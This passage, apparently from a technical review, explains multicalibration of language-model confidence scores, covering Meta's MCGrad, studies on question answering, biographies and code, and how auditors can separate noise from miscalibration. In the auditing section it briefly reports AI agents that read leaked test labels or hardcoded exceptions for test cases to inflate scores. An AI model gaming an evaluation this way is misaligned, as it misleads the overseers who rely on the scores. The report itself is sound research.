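*MCGrad* describes a multicalibration method that Meta uses in hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions a second. This is the largest known deployment of multicalibration. It takes a more practical approach, in which engineers supply features, such as age and country, instead of a list of groups.

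In each round, a standard boosting program fits about 94 small decision trees to the features and the current score. Because the score is an input, a tree can pick out a region such as "law questions in Spanish with scores above 0.8". The method then multiplies all the log-odds by one constant, usually very close to 1, to make up for the trees' deliberately small steps, and feeds the new scores into the next round.

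Early stopping keeps the original scores if even the first round makes predictions worse on held-out data. As another safeguard, every region must contain at least 160 examples, and the minimum rises as scores approach 0 or 1, reaching about 2,000 near 0.99. Without this rule, a tree could isolate a handful of high-scoring answers that all happened to be right and raise their scores to 1.

The researchers first tested the method on 11 public datasets about topics such as income, loans and medical visits. They used Guy and colleagues' noise-adjusted measure of multicalibration error:

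| Method | Average reduction in error, many automatically generated groups | Average reduction in error, short list of chosen groups |
|---|---|---|
| *MCGrad* | 56% | 54% |
| One round of boosted trees on listed groups | 12% | 51% |
| Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm | 1% | 36% |
| Plain calibration with a rising curve | 10% | 16% |

*MCGrad*'s advantage is large on groups that nobody listed but much smaller on listed groups, where it had the lowest error on only 5 of the 11 datasets. However, the two methods designed for listed groups received the list, and *MCGrad* did not. A developer who must give users accurate scores for particular groups should therefore include those groups among the features and check each one separately.

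The multicalibration error more than doubled on six of the datasets when the method stopped after one round. On four of the larger datasets, the method ran for between 20 and 35 rounds. It still took only about 20 microseconds per prediction, regardless of the number of groups. With 1,000 groups, the one-round method took 1,292 microseconds and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm took 5,019.

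Meta then ran live A/B tests of the new method on 27 models that already used Platt scaling, which fits a single S-shaped curve from scores to probabilities. The new method did significantly better on 24 of them and replaced Platt scaling in those models.

On a second platform, the researchers compared 120 models with and without the method. ECE improved for 86% of them, and the median change was a 54% fall. But in a later comparison of 65 models, ECE rose by at least 26% in the worst tenth. The researchers examined a sample of the bad results and found that most came from mistakes in setting up the data, such as training and testing on different populations.

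Unlike assistants, these models make yes-or-no predictions from features that Meta already has. Predicting whether an answer is correct is also a yes-or-no problem, so the method should carry over in principle, but the researchers did not test it on text embeddings. A developer would first have to turn each question and answer into useful features, such as subject, language, length and counts of hesitant phrases.

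Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) later proved, in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, that the error on the training data falls at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of repeated rounds, provided each round fits its trees well enough. Halving this error bound therefore takes four times as many rounds. Their guarantee for new data is much weaker, because halving that bound takes 64 times as many labels as well as four times as many rounds. It also assumes that the corrections change smoothly with the score, and corrections from ordinary decision trees don't.

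### The added cost of each answer

Deciding which groups an answer belongs to usually takes the most computation when an assistant is running. The two methods that Detommaso and colleagues used, clustering embeddings and asking a model yes-or-no questions, require very different amounts of computation.

Here is a rough estimate for a question of 200 tokens (pieces of text, usually short words or parts of words) and an answer of 800. It assumes that writing a token takes five times as much computation as reading one, and that each yes-or-no question adds 50 tokens to read and one to write. The waiting times are order-of-magnitude estimates.

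| How the operator assigns groups | Added cost | Added wait |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up known facts, such as the user's language | Almost nothing | Microseconds |
| Counting phrases and running boosted trees | Almost nothing | Under a millisecond |
| Embedding the text with a model that costs 1% as much per token | 0.2% | About 10 milliseconds |
| Asking ten questions in one call to a model that costs 10% as much | 4% | Under a second |
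| Asking ten questions in one call to the assistant's own model | 37% | About a second |
| Asking ten questions in ten separate calls to the assistant's own model | 250% | About a second, if the calls run together |

The last row takes so much computation because the model reads the whole exchange ten times. Long written reasoning doesn't change these percentages much, since the assistant has to write the reasoning before the labelling model can read it. Asking the assistant's own model in a separate call whether its answer is correct, as Fedorova and colleagues did to get their starting scores, would add another 25%.

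Operators can reduce both the computation and the delay. They can assign groups that depend only on the question, such as subject and language, while the assistant is still writing, so these groups add no delay. Groups based on the reasoning can't be assigned until it is finished, but the operator may not need them for every answer. If the operator only needs to decide whether an answer meets a 75% confidence threshold for release, it can make the extra call only when the score that takes less computation is close to 75%. If that happens for one answer in five, the average extra computation from a single call to the assistant's own model falls from 37% to about 7%. The developer must fit the correction under the same rule, so that the groups mean the same thing in the training data as they do in use.

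## What experiments on language models have found

Raw confidence scores from language models are often so poorly calibrated that almost any correction improves them. A study that compares multicalibrated scores only with raw ones therefore can't show whether using groups helped. A more useful study also compares them with scores from plain recalibration, which corrects all answers in the same way regardless of group. Any improvement over plain recalibration comes from the group information, or at least from the more flexible correction that goes with it.

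### Question answering with older models

Detommaso and colleagues ran the first study of this kind on StableBeluga-13B, Mistral-7B, Bloomz-7b1 and Flan-T5-base, all long outdated. For every possible answer to a question, they asked the model whether the answer was true or false and recorded the probability it assigned to "True". They treated the answer with the highest probability as the model's answer and that probability as its confidence. They fitted each correction on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest.

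They tried two kinds of plain recalibration. Linear scaling fits one shift and one slope to the log-odds of all the scores. Binning replaces each score with the accuracy observed at that score. The last column below is their multicalibration procedure with all four remedies for overfitting. The figures are the gASCE for topics in MMLU, averaged over the four models:

| Topic | Raw | Linear scaling | Binning | Multicalibration |
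|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.126 | 0.010 | 0.048 | 0.009 |
| Medicine | 0.062 | 0.007 | 0.055 | 0.006 |
| Security | 0.149 | 0.038 | 0.033 | 0.024 |
| Computer science | 0.082 | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| Political science | 0.079 | 0.047 | 0.022 | 0.044 |
| Psychology | 0.045 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| Religion | 0.089 | 0.068 | 0.033 | 0.064 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.026 | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.030 |
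| Average of all 16 topics | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.023 |

In law, multicalibration cut the typical gap between confidence and accuracy from 36 points to 9, while linear scaling, which doesn't take the topic into account, cut it to 10. The difference between the two methods is much smaller than the variation between models. Across all 16 topics, linear scaling achieved 94% of multicalibration's reduction in average gASCE.

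Binning did best in computer science, political science, psychology and religion, but was erratic elsewhere. In history, the basic multicalibration procedure did best, at 0.018, while linear scaling made calibration slightly worse. On the miscellaneous questions, only the basic procedure improved calibration, and the other four corrections made it worse.

The fifth correction was the regression for multiaccuracy, which makes one adjustment per group. Its gASCE was within 0.0004 of linear scaling's in every topic, so the group adjustments had almost no effect. Perhaps the model's own topic labels were poor, or the errors were similar across topics. In either case, some of multicalibration's small advantage may come from adjusting the scores in more places rather than from using groups.

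The Brier scores, for which the groups were clusters of similar questions, look much the same. On MMLU, the Brier score was 0.305 for the raw scores, 0.228 after linear scaling and 0.225 after multicalibration. Multicalibration and linear scaling tied to four decimal places on two of the six question sets.

One of those ties was on the mathematics set MathQA, where every method except the basic procedure sorted right answers from wrong ones with 77.8% accuracy and had a Brier score of about 0.173. Stating 22% confidence for every answer would give the same results if 22% of the answers were right. The questions have five options, so the models were close to guessing. The methods seem to have tied because neither the scores nor the clusters helped identify which guesses were correct.

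The starting score made a bigger difference than the groups. When the researchers took confidence from the probabilities of the answer options instead, linear scaling alone reached 0.208 on MMLU, well below the 0.225 that multicalibration had achieved. This also changed which answers the models chose, so the comparison isn't exact. Groups helped most on TriviaQA when the starting score was the average probability of the words in the answer, with the regression with groups scoring 0.180 and linear scaling 0.192.

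### Claims in biographies

Using groups made a much larger difference in a study of longer text. In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) had Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct write biographies of 8,541 people who appear in a collection of Google queries. A language model split the biographies into single claims, such as a date of birth, and checked each against Wikipedia. This gave about 207,000 labelled claims for Llama and 298,000 for Mistral.

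Liu and Wu grouped people in the biographies by sex or gender, region of nationality, whether they play professional sport, and whether they have an entry in the film database IMDb. They also grouped them by the number of facts about them in Wikidata, a free online database, as a rough measure of how much information about them is online. These attributes, used singly and in pairs, gave 77 overlapping groups.

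They tested three starting scores:

- the share of four further biographies of the same person that supported the claim
- the probability of "true" when the model judged the claim true or false
- the model's rating of its confidence from 1 to 5, averaged using the probability of each rating

After plain recalibration with Platt scaling, the typical gap over all of Llama's claims was only one or two points. The gap in the worst group was far larger:

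| Starting score (Llama) | Raw | Platt scaling | Regression with groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between biographies | 65 points | 24 points | 8 points |
| True or false | 45 points | 25 points | 8 points |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 26 points | 26 points | 9 points |

The last row is the clearest evidence in any of these studies that groups can matter. The ratings were already fairly good on average, so plain recalibration had little to correct and didn't improve the worst group. That group improved only when recalibration took groups into account. For the other two scores, plain recalibration narrowed the worst group's gap a lot, but the remaining gap of about 25 points would still badly mislead anyone reading about a person in that group.

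Even a large improvement in the worst group barely changes the overall Brier score, because that group is a small share of all claims. For the ratings, the overall score fell from 0.177 to 0.161 with plain recalibration and to 0.150 with recalibration that used groups.

Recalibrating with groups helped most on the same kinds of people for both models. Liu and Wu found that plain recalibration failed worst on people with few Wikidata entries, especially those from Europe and the Middle East. These people presumably appear less often in training data, so the models have less information about them. Using groups made calibration slightly worse for a few other kinds of people, but confidence for those was already accurate to within about 5 points.

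Some of the error that the groups corrected may have been in the labels. The checker counted a claim as correct if Wikipedia supported it, and little-known people tend to have short articles, so it may have marked some true claims about them as wrong. Having people check a sample of claims, half of them about little-known subjects, would help settle this.

The benefit was also smaller with less data. On a second collection of 683 people, where the starting score was agreement between biographies, using groups reduced Llama's worst gap only from 22 points to 19. For Mistral, Platt scaling was better calibrated over all claims than either method that used groups. Even this smaller collection had about 18,000 labelled claims for Llama and 25,000 for Mistral, more than many developers could pay professionals to check.

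Liu and Wu also tested methods that delete doubtful claims until everything left in a biography is correct with a target probability, such as 90%. Ordinary methods reached this target over all biographies but missed it in some groups. Adding groups helped on average, though far less than it had helped the confidence scores, and it had no effect on the smaller collection. This task has only one label per biography, so there is much less data to learn from.

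### Computer code and the skill score

Code is convenient for testing calibration because a program can check whether each answer is correct. In *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025) used three open reasoning models: Qwen3-Coder (30 billion parameters), GPT-OSS (20 billion) and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model wrote ten solutions to every problem in three benchmarks, and a solution counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests. The confidence score before recalibration was the average probability of the tokens in the model's whole output, including its reasoning.

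They report the Brier skill score, which compares a Brier score *B* with the score from stating the overall accuracy *r* for every answer:

skill = (r(1 − r) − B) / r(1 − r)

A perfect score has a skill of 1, and stating the overall accuracy every time has a skill of 0. In the history-and-law example, overall accuracy was 80%, so r(1 − r) = 0.16. Stating each domain's accuracy gave a Brier score of 0.1375, which is a skill of 0.14.

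The groups were the complexity of the code, its length and the programming language. The last column is for the multicalibration procedure of Detommaso and colleagues:

| Benchmark and model | Raw | Binning | Multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-Coder | −0.54 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| MultiPL-E, Qwen3-Coder | −0.35 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| MultiPL-E, GPT-OSS | −2.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
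| MultiPL-E, DeepSeek | −1.63 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| McEval, Qwen3-Coder | −0.24 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| McEval, GPT-OSS | −0.23 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| McEval, DeepSeek | −0.67 | 0.11 | 0.48 |

Campos and colleagues report an improvement of 1.03 over the raw scores and 0.37 over ordinary calibration, but the eight results in the table show average improvements of 1.07 over raw scores and 0.19 over binning. On those averages, about four-fifths of the total gain came from ordinary recalibration by binning.

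That fraction somewhat understates what the groups contribute, because it depends on how bad the raw scores were. GPT-OSS seems to have solved about 95% of the MultiPL-E problems, so stating 95% every time would give a Brier score of only about 0.04. Its raw scores had a Brier score of about 0.14, which gives a skill of −2.07, so almost any correction would have improved them greatly. Measured from zero skill, where a score starts to be useful, binning reached an average of 0.16 and multicalibration reached 0.35.

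The best single result is also less impressive than it appears. GPT-OSS's skill on LiveCodeBench rose from 0.24 with binning to 0.76 with groups, but Campos and colleagues note that this model mostly failed by producing no usable code. A group for very short code would catch those cases, but users could also spot them by looking at the output. The benefit for Qwen3-Coder is more convincing. When the researchers left out its answers without code, its skill still rose from 0.28 with binning to 0.42 with groups. Its ECE also rose slightly, from 0.050 to 0.069, so its confidence scores were a little worse calibrated overall.

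Of the three kinds of group, programming language mattered most and complexity least. Complexity and length overlap a good deal, since complicated programs tend to be long, but using all three kinds gave the best results on McEval. Language mattered because Platt scaling worked much better in some languages than in others. In Rust, Qwen3-Coder's typical gap on McEval was 75 points with raw scores, 50 after Platt scaling and 19 with multicalibration. In Lua, the gap was 18 points with both Platt scaling and multicalibration.

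A linear regression with group terms had an average skill of 0.36, slightly better than multicalibration, but the logistic version had only 0.15, no better than binning. In the biography study, however, the logistic version was almost always the best, so a developer should probably try both. The basic multicalibration procedure, without the remedies for overfitting, had a skill of −0.30, which is worse than stating the overall accuracy.

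### What groups add after recalibration

The studies use different measures, but they can all be compared by how much lower the Brier score is with groups than with plain recalibration. (For the code study, this can be calculated from the skill scores because r(1 − r) cancels.) The table also includes a study by Fedorova and colleagues, which tested Qwen3-8B with groups based on topics and written reasoning.

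| Study | Groups | Further cut in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Detommaso and colleagues, true-or-false score | Clusters of similar questions | 0–2% |
| Liu and Wu, Llama | Attributes of the person | 5–7% |
| Campos and colleagues | Complexity, length, programming language | 4–69% |
| Fedorova and colleagues | Topics and reasoning | 18–26% |

These percentages leave out the gain from plain recalibration, which was usually larger.

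Groups seem to help when they separate answers the model tends to get right from those it tends to get wrong at the same confidence score. Grouping by programming language, such as Rust or Python, does this for a coding model, and so does grouping by whether the reasoning wavers between two answers. Grouping questions into clusters helped the weak models of 2024 very little. Grouping by topic alone cut Qwen3-8B's Brier score by 7% on MMLU and 23% on PopQA. Newer models' abilities may vary more across topics, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

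Even a good algorithm is little use if its groups miss the source of the error. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) concerns language models that decide which of two responses is better. These judges may be biased towards longer responses or towards responses from their own family of models. Clusters are unlikely to isolate the length bias, because it depends on how the two responses compare. The paper's method gives *MCGrad* features that compare the responses and lets it search for the groups. On every dataset, this method matched or beat Platt scaling and two methods with fixed groups, in both accuracy and calibration within groups.

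### Models that are already nearly multicalibrated

Sometimes a trained model needs no correction. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on models for tables, images and text. The language models were small classifiers that judged, for example, whether a comment was toxic, and none of the models tested was a chat assistant. Each dataset had 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as women over a certain age or comments that mention Muslims.

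The table gives the calibration error in the worst group, measured with a smoothed version of the ECE that needs no bins. The plain method fits a rising curve that maps scores to probabilities, and the multicalibration algorithm is the original from Hébert-Johnson et al.

| Data and model | As trained | Rising curve | Multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical survey, small neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 |
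| Medical survey, random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.104 |
| Medical survey, naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 |
| Toxic comments, DistilBERT | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| Product reviews, ResNet-56 | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.047 |

The neural network and the random forest were already well calibrated overall. No correction clearly improved calibration for either model's worst group, and multicalibration made it worse for the random forest. For models like these, gains were also small or absent on most of the other tabular datasets, though multicalibration reduced the worst group's error by 0.03 to 0.07 on a set of mortgage applications. Naive Bayes, a crude method known for extreme probabilities, improved a great deal, but the plain curve achieved most of that improvement.

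Multicalibration was more useful for images and text, where it reduced the worst group's error in five of six cases. The largest improvement was from 0.07 to 0.02, on images of tissue. With DistilBERT, however, the plain curve beat multicalibration even on the worst group, so it isn't safe to assume that accounting for groups produced the improvements. The plain curve also has no settings to choose, whereas the multicalibration algorithms needed long searches for settings that didn't overfit.

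Multicalibration also used data that the model could have learned from. On the mortgage data, the worst group's error was lowest when the researchers held back 40% of the training data for the correction, but the model was most accurate when they held back only 10%. Holding back 40% instead of 10% lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points. On the medical survey, the multicalibration results are identical for all six kinds of model, which suggests that the best version used all the data for the correction and none to train the model. Its accuracy was 83.5%, compared with 86.4% for the neural network on its own.

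That trade-off matters less for a finished assistant, but the comparison with plain recalibration still applies. If an assistant is well calibrated overall, its developer should check calibration within groups before applying a correction, because there may be little to correct. But good overall calibration doesn't guarantee good calibration within each group, as the biography ratings showed.

### Why training alone might be enough

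*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) offers a theoretical reason why some models end up nearly multicalibrated. The paper proves that the network of a given size with the lowest possible squared loss (the Brier score) is multicalibrated on every group that a sufficiently smaller network can recognise, except at a limited number of "unlucky" sizes.

The idea is that a patch lowers the loss but makes the predictor larger. Leaving out some technical details, the argument goes like this:

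1. Suppose the best network of some size has a multicalibration error of 0.1 on one of these groups.
2. Adding a small network that recognises the group, and shifts the scores by 0.1 in the right direction, lowers the squared loss by at least 0.1² = 0.01. The best network of this slightly larger size must do at least as well.
3. Even a network that says 50% every time has a loss of 0.25, so the lowest possible loss can fall by 0.01 at most 25 times.
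4. If we increase the size by one patch at a time, the best network can therefore fail at no more than 25 of the sizes we pass through. Out of a thousand such sizes, at least 975 are safe.

A smaller error target allows more unlucky sizes. For an error of 0.01, each patch is only guaranteed to lower the loss by 0.0001, so there could be 2,500 unlucky sizes. The theorem also doesn't identify which sizes are unlucky, so nobody can use it to show that a particular model's size isn't one of them.

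The theorem's strongest assumption is that training finds the lowest loss any network of that size could achieve. Hansen and colleagues call this idealised, and real training doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also assumes that the loss is measured over all cases, whereas developers minimise it on a sample, which a large network can partly memorise. In Hansen and colleagues' experiments, the small networks for tabular data were mostly close to multicalibrated, while several much larger image and text models weren't. These results are consistent with the theorem, but they suggest that size alone isn't enough for multicalibration.

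The theorem applies even less directly to an assistant's stated confidence. Developers train an assistant first to predict text and then to produce responses that human raters or automatic graders score highly. Unless they also penalise the squared difference between its stated confidence and the correctness label, the theorem gives no reason to expect that confidence to be right in every domain. The theorem would be more relevant if developers trained a separate network to read each answer and predict whether it was correct.

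### Frontier assistants and stated percentages

The experiments on question answering, biographies and code all used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, well behind the leading models of the time. None of the experiments corrected a percentage the model wrote in its reply, which is the confidence that users of an assistant see.

Liu and Wu first asked their models to write down a confidence, on scales such as 1 to 5 or 1 to 100. They found the numbers unreliable, so they used the probabilities behind the ratings instead. Both models were small ones from 2023, which makes this weak evidence about current assistants.

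Groups may matter more for stated percentages than for the scores in these studies. A score computed from token probabilities can take thousands of values, and plain recalibration can adjust different values differently. If an assistant states 90% for most of its answers, plain recalibration can only replace 90% with one other number. Distinguishing further between those answers requires information from outside the score, such as their group. Current models' calibration also differs widely between domains, which groups could help correct. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, ECE differs sixfold between logic and trivia.

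An outsider could run the missing experiment, because it needs only the assistant's answers, its stated confidence percentages, correctness labels and a list of groups. With 10,000 labelled answers and a dozen common domains, they could fit a plain correction and a grouped one on the same data and compare them on fresh answers. The first result to check would be the gap between confidence and accuracy in the worst domain after the plain correction. If that gap is only a few points, the developer may not need the grouped correction.

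## Checking the standard before and after deployment

A hospital or regulator often has to judge an assistant that somebody else built. The auditor has a sample of answers, each with a stated confidence and a correctness label, and must decide whether the assistant meets the standard.

### How noise looks like miscalibration

Suppose an assistant's confidence is exactly right, and one cell contains 25 answers scored 0.8. On average 20 will be right, but a particular sample may well have 18 or 23. Across many such samples, the gap between observed accuracy and 0.8 averages 6.3 percentage points, even though the true gap is zero. These gaps don't cancel when the auditor sums over cells, because the error formula takes absolute values.

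Picking out the worst cell exaggerates the problem. Among 200 such cells, the largest gap will typically be about 24 points, or 14 right answers in a cell instead of 20.

| Labels per cell | Labels for 200 cells | Average gap for a perfect assistant | Typical worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5,000 | 6.3 points | 24 points |
| 100 | 20,000 | 3.2 points | 12 points |
| 400 | 80,000 | 1.6 points | 6 points |

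If a standard allows an average calibration gap of 5 points, an auditor with 25 labels per cell and ten cells per domain would fail a perfectly calibrated assistant in about four out of five domains.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for real questions, so it is hard to check how much of a measured error is noise. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated worlds where the true probabilities are known. In one, a fixed rule scores a research paper on eight factors, adds a small random adjustment and accepts the paper if the total is high enough. A memo describes only some of the factors. The exact chance of acceptance given the memo is the average chance across all the hidden situations that fit it, weighted by how probable each one is.

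They then audited these exact probabilities as if a model had produced them, with ten confidence bins and about 50 groups. The true multicalibration error was zero by construction. The estimated error shrank as the samples grew, but it was positive at every sample size they tried, both for paper acceptance and in a second world about loan defaults. A positive estimate is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a fault. The measurement could still rank predictors, since one that gave the overall rate for every case scored clearly worse than a fitted model.

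### From a measurement to a verdict

The auditor should use fresh answers and keep the labels away from the developer, since removing labels the developer has already seen may not help. Dai and colleagues had AI agents write prediction programs and gave some of them access to the labelled test cases. One program looked up the labels and scored 100%. Its expected accuracy under the true probabilities was 96.1%, below the 97.5% that the best possible program would achieve. Without the label file, its score on the test labels fell to 83.8%. Another agent wrote eleven exceptions for particular test cases into its program, so removing the file had no effect.

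To find out how much error to expect from noise, the auditor can simulate a perfect assistant:

1. Keep the audited answers, their groups and their confidence scores.
2. Replace each correctness label with a simulated one, drawn from the stated probability as in outcome indistinguishability.
3. Compute the multicalibration error with these labels.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and compare the real error with the results.

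If the real error is larger than 95% of the simulated errors, noise is an unlikely explanation. The simulation uses the same cell sizes and the same search for the worst cell as the real audit, so it accounts for how both affect the error.

An error within the simulated range doesn't justify a pass, because with few enough labels almost any assistant would be within it. For a pass, the auditor needs an interval that excludes gaps above the tolerance. Here are four possible results for a cell scored 0.8, with a tolerance of 5 points:

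| Answers | Observed accuracy | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% | 65–82% | Undecided |
| 1,000 | 74% | 71–77% | Undecided, though confidence is too high |
| 1,000 | 70% | 67–73% | Fail |
| 1,000 | 79% | 76–81% | Pass |

It makes sense for a standard to allow "undecided" as a verdict and to say who pays for more labels when it occurs.

As with the label budget for 200 cells, each interval must be wider for all of them to hold at once. With 1,000 answers per cell, all scored 0.8, the intervals extend about 4.6 percentage points each way, so even a perfectly calibrated assistant would barely pass. Testing the average gap in each group needs far fewer labels than testing every cell, and is probably a better basis for the verdict.

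The squared error has an advantage here because the auditor can subtract the noise. In a cell with *n* answers and accuracy *a*, noise adds a(1 − a)/n to the squared gap on average, or 0.0064 for 25 answers at 80% accuracy. The auditor can get the right correction on average by using the observed accuracy for *a* and dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*. The absolute gap has no equally simple correction.

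A limit on weighted error allows larger errors in small groups, so the auditor should report each group's error in two ways: weighted by each cell's share of all answers, as Dai and colleagues do, and among the group's own answers, as Fedorova and colleagues do. If answers about children's medicines are 1% of all answers and confidence in them is 20 points too high, the first figure is 0.002 and the second is 0.20 (before squaring). The auditor should give each figure with its interval and the number of labels used to calculate it.

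### When there are too many groups to list

With 35 groups and 11 confidence values, a computer can check all 385 cells at once. Checking every group that a small decision tree could define is much harder, and in that case the stricter standard is easier to check than the weaker one.

Okoroafor compares the two tasks for an auditor who can search the class only by fitting a group to weighted data. To compute the swap error, the auditor can run two searches at each confidence value, one for the group with the most overconfidence and one for the group with the most underconfidence. The auditor then takes the larger of the two errors at each value and adds these up across all values.

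For the ordinary error, one group must serve for all values, so the auditor has to try every combination of gap directions, the same search that Okoroafor's learning algorithm avoids:

| Confidence values | Searches for the swap error | Searches for the ordinary error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 22 | 2,048 |
| 21 | 42 | 2.1 million |
| 101 | 202 | 2.5 × 10^30 |

The last row describes an assistant that states its confidence in whole percentages. Merging these scores into 11 bins makes the search feasible, but errors in opposite directions can then cancel within a bin.

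A better method won't remove the difficulty in general. Okoroafor proves that even approximating the ordinary error is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution. For some classes, it is therefore easier to train a multicalibrated predictor than to measure the error of one someone else has trained.

The swap error is easier to compute than the ordinary one but takes more labels. With *m* confidence values and VC dimension *d*, Okoroafor's methods need about md/ε² labels for the swap error and (d + m)/ε² for the ordinary one. For the 200 trillion small trees from the discussion of computation (*d* at most 47), with 11 confidence values and a precision ε of 0.05, the swap error needs about 207,000 labels and the ordinary error about 23,000, ignoring constants. The proven minimum for the swap error grows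 only as √(md)/ε², so a method that needs fewer labels may exist.

An assistant with a low swap error passes both standards. If the swap error is high, the auditor can still estimate the ordinary error to within a factor of √m using fewer than 4m searches, where m is the number of values. For 11 values, the factor is about 3.3.

### Predicting the assistant's errors

A less formal audit uses ordinary regression software. Every confidence score implies an expected Brier score for that answer. If the assistant's stated probability *p* is accurate, this is p(1 − p), or 0.16 at 80%. In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) asked when a second model can predict the assistant's Brier score better than this formula does.

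For any answer, with correctness label *y*:

(y − p)² = p(1 − p) + (y − p)(1 − 2p)

The first term on the right is the assistant's own estimate, so a second model can improve on it only by predicting the last term, which is the calibration error, *y* − *p*, multiplied by a number that depends only on the score. A second model that beats the assistant's estimate therefore identifies answers on which the confidence is wrong. Gollakota and colleagues also prove the converse.

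The assistant that states 80% for everything has an implied Brier score of 0.16 in both history and law. The actual scores are 0.07 in history, where it is right 95% of the time, and 0.25 in law, where it is right 65% of the time. A second model that predicts the score from the confidence alone can't do better than predicting 0.16 every time, because the assistant is calibrated overall. If the second model is also given the question, it can learn the difference between the subjects, and the auditor can start with the answers where its prediction is furthest from 0.16.

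The auditor would fit the second model on half of the labelled answers and test it on the other half. In Gollakota and colleagues' experiments, the second model's advantage grew with the audited predictor's multicalibration error and was larger in subgroups with worse calibration.

The method can't detect miscalibration when the assistant states 50% confidence. Right and wrong answers both get a Brier score of 0.25 there, so the score is predictable however wrong the confidence is. An assistant that always states 50% would pass this audit. Gollakota and colleagues suggest repeating the test with other scoring rules that have different blind spots. A second model may also find no problem because it is too weak, so a fail is more reliable evidence than a pass.

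Customers may also know things the developer doesn't. In Gollakota and colleagues' example, a hospital that uses a model to screen X-rays also has doctors' notes and patients' histories. The model's scores can be multicalibrated on the developer's data and still be miscalibrated for groups that can be identified only from the hospital's records. A hospital should therefore audit the scores with its own data, even if the developer has published a good result.

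### A new mix of questions

An audit describes the questions in its sample, and the mix of questions changes after release. Suppose that accuracy on each kind of question stays the same and only the proportions change, which statisticians call covariate shift. Let *w(x)* be how many times more common a question is in the new mix than in the old. Then:

average of (y − p) in the new mix = average of w(x)(y − p) in the old mix

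If *w* depends only on which groups an answer belongs to, the right-hand side is a weighted sum of multiaccuracy errors, so a standard that limits those errors also limits the error in the new mix. Suppose law grows from 10% of questions to 50%. Each law answer then counts 5 times as much, and every other answer 0.56 times as much. If the multiaccuracy error is at most 0.01 both for law and for everything else, average confidence in the new mix differs from accuracy by at most 0.056, which is more than five times the original limit.

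Kim, Kern and co-authors named this property universal adaptability in a 2022 paper. A known shift is usually handled by collecting questions from the new mix and reweighting the old data to match. According to *HappyMap* (2023), Kim and co-authors showed that a multiaccurate predictor gives estimates about as good as those from the best weights in a chosen class, without data from the new mix. *Multi-CATE* (2024) uses the same idea to estimate treatment effects in new populations. Multiaccuracy protects only averages, such as overall accuracy. Ye and Li give conditions under which multicalibration itself still holds after a shift. They report that multicalibrated predictors have matched and often beaten reweighting, overall and within subgroups.

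The guarantee fails if the mix of questions changes within a group. The assistant that states 65% for every law answer is right on 84% of statute questions and 46% of case citations. If citations grow from half of its law questions to 80%, its accuracy in law falls to 54%, 11 points below its stated confidence. An assistant that is calibrated on statutes and citations separately would stay calibrated after this change.

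It also fails if accuracy changes on the same kind of question, for example when a legislature rewrites a statute that the assistant learned in its old form. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends the theory to such changes, but the groups must then depend on the outcome as well as the question. They must also include the ratio between the new and old distributions, so the developer has to anticipate the kind of change. An operator can't see the outcome when the assistant answers, and so can't tell which of these groups a new answer belongs to.

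### How well corrections transfer in practice

Fedorova and colleagues fitted corrections for Qwen3-8B on one set of questions and applied them unchanged to another, in all twelve possible directions. These are five of the Brier scores:

| Fitted on, used on | No correction | All answers as one group | Topics | Reasoning | Topics and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.187 | 0.171 | 0.147 | 0.147 |
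| MMLU, TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.259 | 0.272 | 0.184 | 0.190 |
| TriviaQA, PopQA | 0.382 | 0.242 | 0.220 | 0.159 | 0.169 |
| MMLU, PopQA | 0.382 | 0.464 | 0.468 | 0.245 | 0.259 |
| PopQA, MMLU | 0.233 | 0.439 | 0.432 | 0.240 | 0.269 |

The correction kept most of its benefit when moved between MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which are similar. The worst results came from moving it between MMLU, where the model was right 83% of the time, and PopQA, where it was right 21% of the time. Universal adaptability doesn't apply there, because no reweighting of MMLU's multiple-choice questions produces PopQA's short-answer ones.

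Compared with no correction, the correction without groups worsened the Brier score in five of the twelve directions, the topic correction in three, and the reasoning correction in only one. The reasoning correction also beat the combined correction in eleven directions. Topics from one benchmark may fit another badly, whereas "the reasoning expresses uncertainty" means the same thing in both. But when Fedorova and colleagues fitted the reasoning correction on MMLU, it still left a typical gap of 38 points within PopQA's topics, compared with 11 points for the combined correction fitted on PopQA itself. A developer who moves into a new field should therefore assume they will need new labels for it.

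A related study measured errors among the questions a model chooses to answer, which is a different target from calibration. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set confidence thresholds for three small open models so that at most 10% of the answers they gave to science questions would be wrong. They used equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions to set the thresholds, then tested on a mix in which half were hard. This table shows how often the error rate exceeded 10% in repeated trials:

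| Model | One threshold | A threshold for each difficulty level |
|---|---|---|
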